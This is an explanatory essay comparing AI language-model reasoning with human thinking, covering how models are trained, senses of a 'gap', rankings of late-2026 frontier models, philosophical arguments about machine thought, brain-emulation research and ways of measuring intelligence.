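# How AI reasoning compares with human thinking, and whether the gap is expected to close

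## What is being compared, and what a gap can mean

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through steps that each rest on the ones before. Philosophers have studied human reasoning since antiquity, and computer scientists have tried to build machines that can reason since the 1950s. The most successful of those machines at the end of 2026 are language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, and often images too, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

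People now use language models to write software, draft legal documents and work on open problems in mathematics. Whether the models have caught up with human thinking depends on the kind of reasoning, which humans they are compared with, and what counts as a gap.

### Kinds of reasoning

Deduction works out what must be true if the premises are true. If every train to Leeds stops at Wakefield, and this is a train to Leeds, it will stop at Wakefield. Induction goes from cases to a general expectation. A commuter whose Monday train has run late for two months expects it to run late next Monday, but she may be wrong if the timetable changes. Analogy applies the structure of a familiar case to a new one. Someone who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through can guess that a thin wire lets less current through. Planning arranges actions to reach a goal. For example, a cook puts the potatoes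 in the oven before starting on the fish so that both are ready at seven.

Real problems mix these kinds of reasoning. A doctor may remember a similar patient, rely on a pattern across hundreds of cases, rule out a disease because it would have caused a fever, and order the quick test before the slow one. For machines, deduction differs from the others because a program can often check whether a proof or a calculation is right, while nobody can write a program that checks whether an analogy is apt.

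### How a language model comes to reason

Developers first train the network to predict text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is", the next token is "Paris", and the network gives it a probability of 0.6. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.11. The procedure then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and geography this way, without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

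After this stage, the model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

A reasoning model goes through one more stage, usually reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or code that must pass tests. The model writes, say, sixteen attempts, each with its working and a final answer. If four of the answers are right, the training procedure makes the text of those four attempts more probable and that of the other twelve less probable. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to come before right answers become common, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result, and dropping an approach that has failed. The text the model writes before its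 answer is called its chain of thought. It reads like a person thinking aloud, but nothing in the training guarantees that it accurately records how the network reached the answer.

Longer working helps because a language model performs a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. To give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it has to fit the whole multiplication into very few passes through the network. If it first writes that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and that 47 times 6 is 282, each pass handles a small part of the calculation, and the last only has to add two numbers already written down. People use scrap paper for the same purpose. Extra text also leaves room to catch a mistake, and a system can write several solutions and keep the most common answer, but no amount of working will supply a missing fact.

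Developers now sell this extra computation as a setting. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes four "thinking levels" that let customers trade cost against quality. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always writes out reasoning, and users cannot switch it off. The setting can change how models rank. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, compiles an Intelligence Index from nine sets of tasks in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads this index at its highest setting but only ties with its rivals at a lower one. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the matter, says reasoning models were central to the past two years' improvement. Its economists also found, in *The demand for frontier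 intelligence*, that weekly requests to its large reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold.

Results also depend on the software around the model, called the harness, which feeds the model its tasks, keeps its notes and gives it tools such as a web browser. On one coding test, Google reported 12.8% for Neon in a plain harness and 39.0% for the same model in Google's own harness. A claim about what "the AI" can do is therefore about a particular model, harness and amount of computation.

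### Knowledge and fluid reasoning

Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished it from what he called crystallised intelligence, the facts and practised skills a person builds up over a lifetime. A pub quiz tests crystallised intelligence, while a board game that is new to all the players mostly tests fluid reasoning, at least at first.

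Reasoning and knowledge are unusually hard to tell apart in language models. A model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that text may have included a question meant to test reasoning, along with its solution. Examiners face the same problem with a student who has memorised ten years of past papers. The usual remedy is to keep questions secret. In the latest version of its index, Artificial Analysis drew 60% of the weight from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) whose questions or answers are private, and one component splits its 1,000 questions evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Secrecy keeps the exact question out of the training text, but a very similar one may still be there. In any case, human experts also rely heavily on knowledge when they reason. A mathematician who meets a new problem, for example, tries methods that worked on old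 ones.

### Which humans

"Human level" covers a wide range. In chess, a program beat a tournament amateur in 1967, a grandmaster in 1988 and the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. During those thirty years, whether computers played at human level depended on which players they were compared with.

Claims about current models have the same ambiguity. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted by thezvi). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The two claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Brown compared the model with the best living experts in fields where it does well. Hong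 used the lower standard of a competent professional, but tested the models on the tasks an actual job involved, which is much less forgiving than choosing fields that suit them.

A fair comparison therefore needs a human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, such as how long they had, whether they could look things up, and whether they were paid. The baseline also depends on how individual results are combined. If ten people attempt ten puzzles and each solves a different one, humans can solve all ten, but the average person scores 10%.

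### Four senses of gap

A capability gap exists where people can do a task and a system cannot, even with several attempts. A visitor who knows no Hungarian cannot read a Hungarian tenancy agreement, however many times they try. A single success shows that a system has a capability. In an example from Anthropic, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (helper programs that each take part of the job) for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and chose to publicise it, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often the model would fail.

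The reliability gap is the difference between solving a task sometimes and solving it every time. If a system succeeds on 70% of independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Both figures are correct, but a developer will tend to quote the first and a sceptic the second. Reliability is harder to achieve on longer tasks. A job of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, comes out right only 36% of the time unless the system detects and corrects its errors.

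A related weakness is answering when it would be better to decline. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of the cases where it lacked the right answer to a factual question. Reliability can also fall while general ability rises. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, but did worse on a test of questions about code because it left out key facts more often. People also forget and bluff, so there is a gap in this sense only where people would do so less under the same conditions.

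The learning-efficiency gap is the difference in how much experience people and AI systems need to learn the same skill. A teenager learns to drive in dozens of hours of practice, while companies that build self-driving cars have collected many millions of miles of driving experience. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. A language model also brings its earlier training to a new task. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, Hindustan Times reported. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether one counts total experience or only the extra experience needed for the new skill.

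A process gap is a difference in how people and AI systems arrive at the same answer. A taxi driver who knows the city and a tourist following a satnav may take the same streets to the station, and an observer could not tell them apart until a road is closed and the satnav has no signal. Process matters in practice mainly because it affects what will happen in conditions that nobody has tested. For someone who wants only the answer and can check it, a different process may not be a defect.

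A system can be ahead in one of these senses and behind in another. A pocket calculator is more capable and reliable at long division than any living person, but it works quite differently from a schoolchild and never learns anything. Thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Some of the users quoted alongside that judgement disagree, though several also keep the model for narrow, well-defined jobs. Capability also varies by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee showed that the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering. Such uneven ability is usually called "jagged". According to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2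 "jagged AGI", though he also used the word "almost". The phrase is close to a contradiction, because AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across the board.

### The strongest models in December 2026

The frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given date, all come from a few companies, and most of the current ones appeared within a ten-day span in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Verified organisations can also use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is second. Google puts its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, third with 61, just above Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, although Google's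 *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Carbon the company's most powerful model. Other measures rank the models differently. Epoch's index has Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra level. On Arena, where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study, are some way behind. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models already available for download, and the gap to the best closed models had grown.

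## The argument that human thought is a material process and can be copied

None of the models described above is a copy of a brain. The best-known argument that a machine could match human thought starts from the brain all the same, because the brain is the only clear example of something that reasons at human level. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thinking is something the brain does.
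2. The brain is a physical system, and its parts behave according to physical laws.
3. People could build another physical system that does whatever the brain does when it thinks.
4. So a machine could think as well as a person.

There is good medical evidence that thinking depends on the brain. A stroke can take away someone's speech, an anaesthetic stops thought within a minute or so, and a few glasses of wine make most people worse at mental arithmetic. This does not by itself show that the brain produces thought, since damage to a radio also ruins music that comes from elsewhere. But injuries to particular regions of the brain remove particular abilities, such as recognising faces or forming new memories, which is what we would expect if the brain did produce thought.

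### Physicalism, functionalism and the Church-Turing thesis

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or depends entirely on physical things. The argument needs only a limited form of it. When a woman splits a restaurant bill in her head and says "twenty-three pounds each", the argument requires every link in the chain of causes leading to her words to be physical. A philosopher who thinks her conscious experience of doing the sum is something in addition to the brain can still accept the argument, provided the experience does not affect neurons in ways that physics cannot account for.

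Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state arises from hearing drops on the window and leads a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. On this view, a state with the same role in a silicon chip would be the same belief. The argument depends on functionalism, or something like it, only if "think" in the conclusion means having a mind. If "think" means solving the problems that people solve, the machine only has to produce the right answers.

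The Church-Turing thesis comes from work that the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published separately in 1936. Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The thesis is that this device can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with unlimited paper and time. An ordinary computer can do whatever Turing's device can, until it runs out of memory.

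The Church-Turing thesis concerns people who follow procedures, and a brain may do other things, so the thesis does not show that a computer can do whatever a brain can, though it is often taken to. An essay in The Point describes the temptation to reason that if a computer can perform any calculation a human can, the human may just be a very sophisticated computer. The premise that thought can be copied needs a stronger claim about physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed one in 1985, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) explains that Deutsch showed Turing's original machine could not do this for quantum systems and introduced the universal quantum computer as the machine that could. Nobody has proved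 the principle. However, a copy of a brain may not need anything so strong, because brains are noisy, and a simulation only has to match a person's brain about as closely as that brain matches itself from one day to the next.

### Turing, Chalmers and Harris

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that a digital computer with enough memory and a suitable program could do well at this. He considered the objection that the nervous system varies continuously while a computer moves in discrete steps, and answered that a computer can approximate a continuous machine so closely that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. He also suggested that people could build something like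 a child's mind and educate it, instead of copying an adult brain. According to The New York Review of Books, he also imagined an "unorganised machine" of neuron-like parts that training would organise, an ancestor of the networks behind current language models.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would amount to artificial intelligence at human level or above. He concluded that such an intelligence will exist within centuries, unless something stops people from using this ability, such as a war or a decision not to.

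Chalmers rejects physicalism about consciousness and has argued for years that a complete physical description of the brain would leave out what experience is like. He still accepts the emulation argument because, for this purpose, he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. If a machine designs better vaccines than any person can, it will change the world whether or not it feels anything.

Chalmers' second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals, and Chalmers grants that it may also have needed a lot of luck. But evolution's example does show that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it.

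The writer Sam Harris brought a similar argument to a wide audience in a 2016 TED talk. His premises were that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. He concluded that machines will eventually go far beyond us. The second and third premises are needed because an emulation alone would only reach human level. As Chalmers noted, making an accurate copy of a brain more accurate does not make it cleverer. To exceed human level, people would have to run the copy faster, modify it, or find a different method.

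### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle accepted that the brain is a physical system that produces thought. But in 1980, he published a thought experiment against the idea that running the right program is enough to produce thought. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it gives in response. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their shape, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

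One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, like a single region of the brain, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply then say that the man would have two sets of abilities, and that his English-speaking abilities are the wrong ones to test for an understanding of Chinese. The dispute has lasted more than forty years, and each side starts from an intuition that the other does not share.

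Searle's position, which he called biological naturalism, is that brains cause consciousness and understanding through their biology, much as stomachs cause digestion. A computer simulation of a stomach digests no food, and a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Searle accepted that a machine could copy human thought if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that running a program was enough. The storm comparison works less well for reasoning than for consciousness. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding only requires producing the right outputs from the inputs, and much reasoning resembles adding in this respect.

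In Searle's story, the answers that come out of the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument does not limit what a machine can do. It concerns the process gap described in the previous section, which may still matter in practice. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that one cannot predict what an AI system will do without considering whether it really wants anything. This is somewhat persuasive for unfamiliar situations, where there is no past behaviour to go on, but less so for a proof, which anyone can check without asking what its author felt.

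### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in several later books argued that mathematicians can do something no computer can. They started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which is the denial of G. It would then be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a statement and its denial. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

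Suppose that a computer program produces a mathematician's reasoning. Everything the program can prove forms a formal system with its own sentence G, which the program cannot prove. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true. She can do something the program cannot, so that program does not produce her reasoning. Because the same steps apply to any other program, Lucas and Penrose concluded that no program can account for human mathematical thought.

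The weak step is the claim that the mathematician "sees that G is true". Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the program can prove that conditional statement as well as she can. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. Since the system is supposed to be her own reasoning, she has to know that she will never contradict herself. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and people do not seem able to establish theirs either. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which Gottlob Frege had founded arithmetic, just as the second volume of Frege's work was going to press.

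Penrose answered that such errors are slips that mathematicians correct, and that the argument concerns only what they would find unassailable after reflection. But the argument still assumes that someone knows that everything mathematicians would accept after reflection is consistent.

Penrose's argument would not rule out thinking machines even if it worked. He holds that the brain is a mechanical system that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. As Chalmers pointed out, engineers could then try to build a device that exploits the same processes. The premise about copying requires only that such a device be a machine, even if it is not a computer in Turing's sense.

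### Skill and the body

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which drew on Wittgenstein and Heidegger (New Statesman, 2023). The AI programs of the time stored facts and rules as explicit symbols, but Dreyfus thought most human skill does not work that way. An experienced driver slows for a wet bend without consulting a rule, and she knows without thinking that the colour of the car behind her does not matter. She has this know-how because she has a body, needs and a life among other people. Writing it all down as rules would require further rules about when to apply the first ones, and so on without end.

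Engineers who built rule-based programs ran into this difficulty and called it the frame problem. A program has to work out which facts an action leaves unchanged and which it makes relevant. In 2000, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving this problem. The general problem is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows out of all proportion as the problem gets larger. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy observes that nobody claims people always solve the problem exactly. They guess what is relevant and are sometimes wrong, and a machine may do the same.

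Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised, and the field later moved away from them. Neural networks learn from examples, and no engineer writes down the rules they end up using. Chalmers noted that Dreyfus allowed for a brain that works by such processes, in which case a machine might work by them too. Dreyfus's point about the body is harder to settle. In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, an interview with Sheffield, the biologist Johannes Jaeger takes the approach called enactivism, which holds that a mind is something a living body does and could not move to another device the way software can. People who become paralysed in adulthood go on reasoning, so a moving body does not seem to be needed at the moment of thought. It may still be needed to acquire concepts in the first place. If so, a machine would need a robot body or a good simulation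 of one, which would make the engineering harder but not impossible.

### Reason, freedom and the immaterial mind

Dualists reject the premise that the brain does all of the thinking. According to Alex Taek-Gwang Lee's *The Thinking Machine* (2026), René Descartes described animals and the human body as automata that follow mechanical laws, and reserved thought for an immaterial mind. To reject the conclusion that thought can be copied, a dualist must also hold that the immaterial part changes what the brain does, and that no machine could have or imitate such a part. Neuroscientists have found no neurons that fire without a physical cause. Chalmers, though sympathetic to dualism about consciousness, saw little evidence for this stronger view, but he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

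A different objection goes back to Immanuel Kant. The philosopher Sasha Mudd revived it in a 2026 essay for Aeon, which the website Science and Culture quotes at length. She had heard a computer scientist define intelligence as optimisation that improves with experience. To Mudd, this was David Hume's view that reason only finds the means to ends that desire has already set. For Kant, reason can also judge whether those ends are worth pursuing. Mudd writes that a merely mechanical being is pushed along by its prior states, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has only imagined.

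Mudd's description of reason is fair. A good doctor told to shorten waiting times will at some point ask whether that is what the patients need. But the contrast with mechanism is less convincing. A chess program's prior states fully determine its moves, yet it chooses them by representing positions that have not yet occurred, so being caused by the past is compatible with acting on a representation of the future. And if people judge their goals with their brains, the same premises apply to that judgment as to everything else the brain does. Mudd's point works better as a criticism of defining intelligence as optimisation, and so of tests that fix the goal in advance and score only the means.

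Other readers of Kant disagree about what follows for machines. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, Hui holds that a machine by definition cannot give itself laws on the basis of reason, because it always follows rules that someone else imposed. But parents and schools also impose rules on children, who still grow up able to think for themselves. Another essay in Aeon also takes from Kant and Hegel the idea that freedom makes humans unique, but it breaks freedom into parts and suggests that anyone who understands them might be able to recreate them.

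### Whether anyone could obtain the model

The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the mind is material but hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being because humans, like the weather, are complex systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, keep changing and never settle into a stable pattern. Without an adequate model, there is no algorithm for a computer to run, however fast it is.

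Landgrebe and Smith's central concept is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which the average over many gamblers is a very poor guide to what will happen to one of them. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5% a round, because half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a gambler who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, a loss of about 5% a round. If he starts with £100 and gets ten heads and ten tails, he is left with about £35. The average over all possible gamblers after those 20 rounds is about £265, because a few of them win very large sums.

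Machine learning relies on new cases resembling those in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so new cases always come to differ from the training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. They also reject the appeal to Deutsch's principle, which they say shows at most that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody already knew its equations and starting state. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and nobody can measure the state of them all. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through an open-ended world and would not predict any other.

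Landgrebe and Smith's point about measurement is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but their other arguments prove less than they want. People also face situations unlike anything in their past, without any guarantee of success, and they cope well enough to count as intelligent. A machine that matched them would not need a guarantee either. It also would not need to predict what a particular person will do next, since identical twins can both think without predicting each other's lives. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of one, which suggests that trial and selection can produce a working system that nobody could have written down in equations.

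### The intractability theorem

The most technical objection comes from van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They accept that human cognition can be treated as a form of computation, but deny that this makes it practical to build. They say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any system developers produce in the short run is, in their words, at best a decoy.

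The proof concerns an imaginary engineer with a perfect supply of data pairing situations with what people did in them. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves suitably in new situations at least slightly more often than chance. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so her program only has to beat 1%. The margin may shrink as the situations get more complicated, as long as it does not shrink too fast, and her method needs only a modest probability of success. If even this easy version is intractable, the reasoning goes, the real task must be at least as hard.

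To show that the engineer's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to one that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved hard. In Hirahara's problem, one receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which is true. If the engineer had a fast method for learning human behaviour, one could run it on the labelled strings. If it produced a program that beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it repeatedly failed, they would not be. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. But that problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems have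 no fast general method. If they are right, the engineer's method cannot exist either.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in this proof. The engineer's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to labelled strings that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on those strings. The proof therefore holds only if her method works on data from any source that a computer could sample efficiently. With that requirement, the proof is no longer about human behaviour and shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern of that kind, which researchers in learning theory have known in some form since the 1980s.

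Guerzhoy illustrated the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real data have structure that a learning method can use. Photographs contain edges and objects, and chess players make legal moves. A summary of a talk by van Rooij at Neerlandistiek (2024) includes the qualification, missing from the headline claim, that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

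One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that really is as hard to learn as the worst case. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand, and nobody can learn a good cipher from its outputs. Guerzhoy answers that such a person works on paper, and the task becomes much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. Leaving those steps out would make the task hard, but it would also be a strange way to define learning to be human-like. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. The journal that had published the theorem published his reply in 2026. Even a repaired theorem would apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, not to emulating a brain.

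In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy added an argument from physicalism. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either something astronomically unlikely happened here or the common belief about hard problems is mistaken. But neither has to be true, because intractability describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, and physical processes on Earth had to solve only one problem of one size. This weakens both Guerzhoy's argument and the theorem's practical implications, since AI developers also have only one problem of one size to solve.

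### How far literal copying has got

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to find out how it is wired and what its parts do. The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between those neurons. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, although a volunteer project called OpenWorm has worked on one since 2011.

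A wiring diagram leaves out the strength of each connection, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how both change with experience. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how others in the head responded, measuring more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals did not travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not wired to.

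The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from an earlier version of the map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, and the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their link. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed also became active. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from the connectome and estimated the unknown properties of the neurons by training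 the network to detect motion. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

These results modestly support the copying premise, because a very simplified copy of the wiring reproduced some of what the brain does. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a video of a brain model of this kind steering a simulated fly's body. The brain map does not include the nerve cord that controls the legs, so other software had to produce the steps. None of these models learns the way a fly does.

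Researchers have mapped small samples of mammal brains and simulated much larger networks, but the simulations don't copy any particular animal's brain. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Later that year, the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. They filled in the connections from general data about cell types and regions, so the model doesn't contain what any individual mouse had learned.

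A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which a team from Harvard and Google published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 million petabytes. Nobody knows how much of that detail an emulation would need. The New Atlantis asked which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation of the mind could leave out. If a neuron's firing and its connections are enough, the job is enormous but finite. If the chemistry inside each synapse matters, the job is far larger. If every particle mattered, Landgrebe and Smith would be right that emulation is impossible.

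### From possibility to methods and dates

None of the objections shows that a machine could not reason as well as a person. Those from Searle and some of the Kantians concern what such a machine would be, rather than what it could do. Lucas and Penrose assume we know that our own reasoning is consistent, but we do not. The copying premise is a very plausible assumption about physics, but it remains unproven because no one has yet copied even the worm.

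The argument gives much less support to any particular method. Language models learn from what people have written, and even if a machine can think, text may not contain enough to learn thinking from. The universal approximation theorem, which is sometimes thought to close this gap, shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as one likes. It doesn't show that training will find the right parameters. Guerzhoy agrees with Landgrebe and Smith about this limit, though they disagree about most things. When he sorted the best-known arguments against language models, he found that a surprising number depend on whether a network can learn the skill in question from a feasible amount of data, which only evidence about actual systems can answer.

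The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) made a related complaint after a talk by Chalmers. It accepted that intelligence comes from a physical brain, but pointed out that computers were already far faster than people and nowhere near intelligent, so speed could not be what was missing. Chalmers agreed that the main obstacle was software, and wrote in his 2010 paper that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

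The premises don't imply a date either. Chalmers listed several predictions by people who broadly accepted the premises. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1993, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. They based these dates on hardware trends, guesses about neuroscience and the history of AI, so someone who accepts every premise can still reject all the dates.

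## How improvement in machine intelligence can be measured

One premise of Harris's argument is that people will keep improving their intelligent machines. Checking this requires a way to tell which of two machines is more intelligent. An engineer can compare the weights of two bicycle frames by putting them on a scale, but to compare the intelligence of two machines, the engineer must first choose a measure, and that choice can determine which machine ranks higher.

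Psychologists have not agreed on a scale for intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence in 1986, each gave a somewhat different answer. Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks Turing's conversation test does not help, because it relies on judges who have no clear definition either. Researchers have since proposed measuring how well a machine does in every possible environment, how efficiently it learns, or how its abilities compare with a list of human ones.

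### Success in every possible environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and summed them up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they expressed this definition as a formula.

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses its next action. In one of their examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change her guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. The formula is:

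Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits usually need a program about as long as the string itself.

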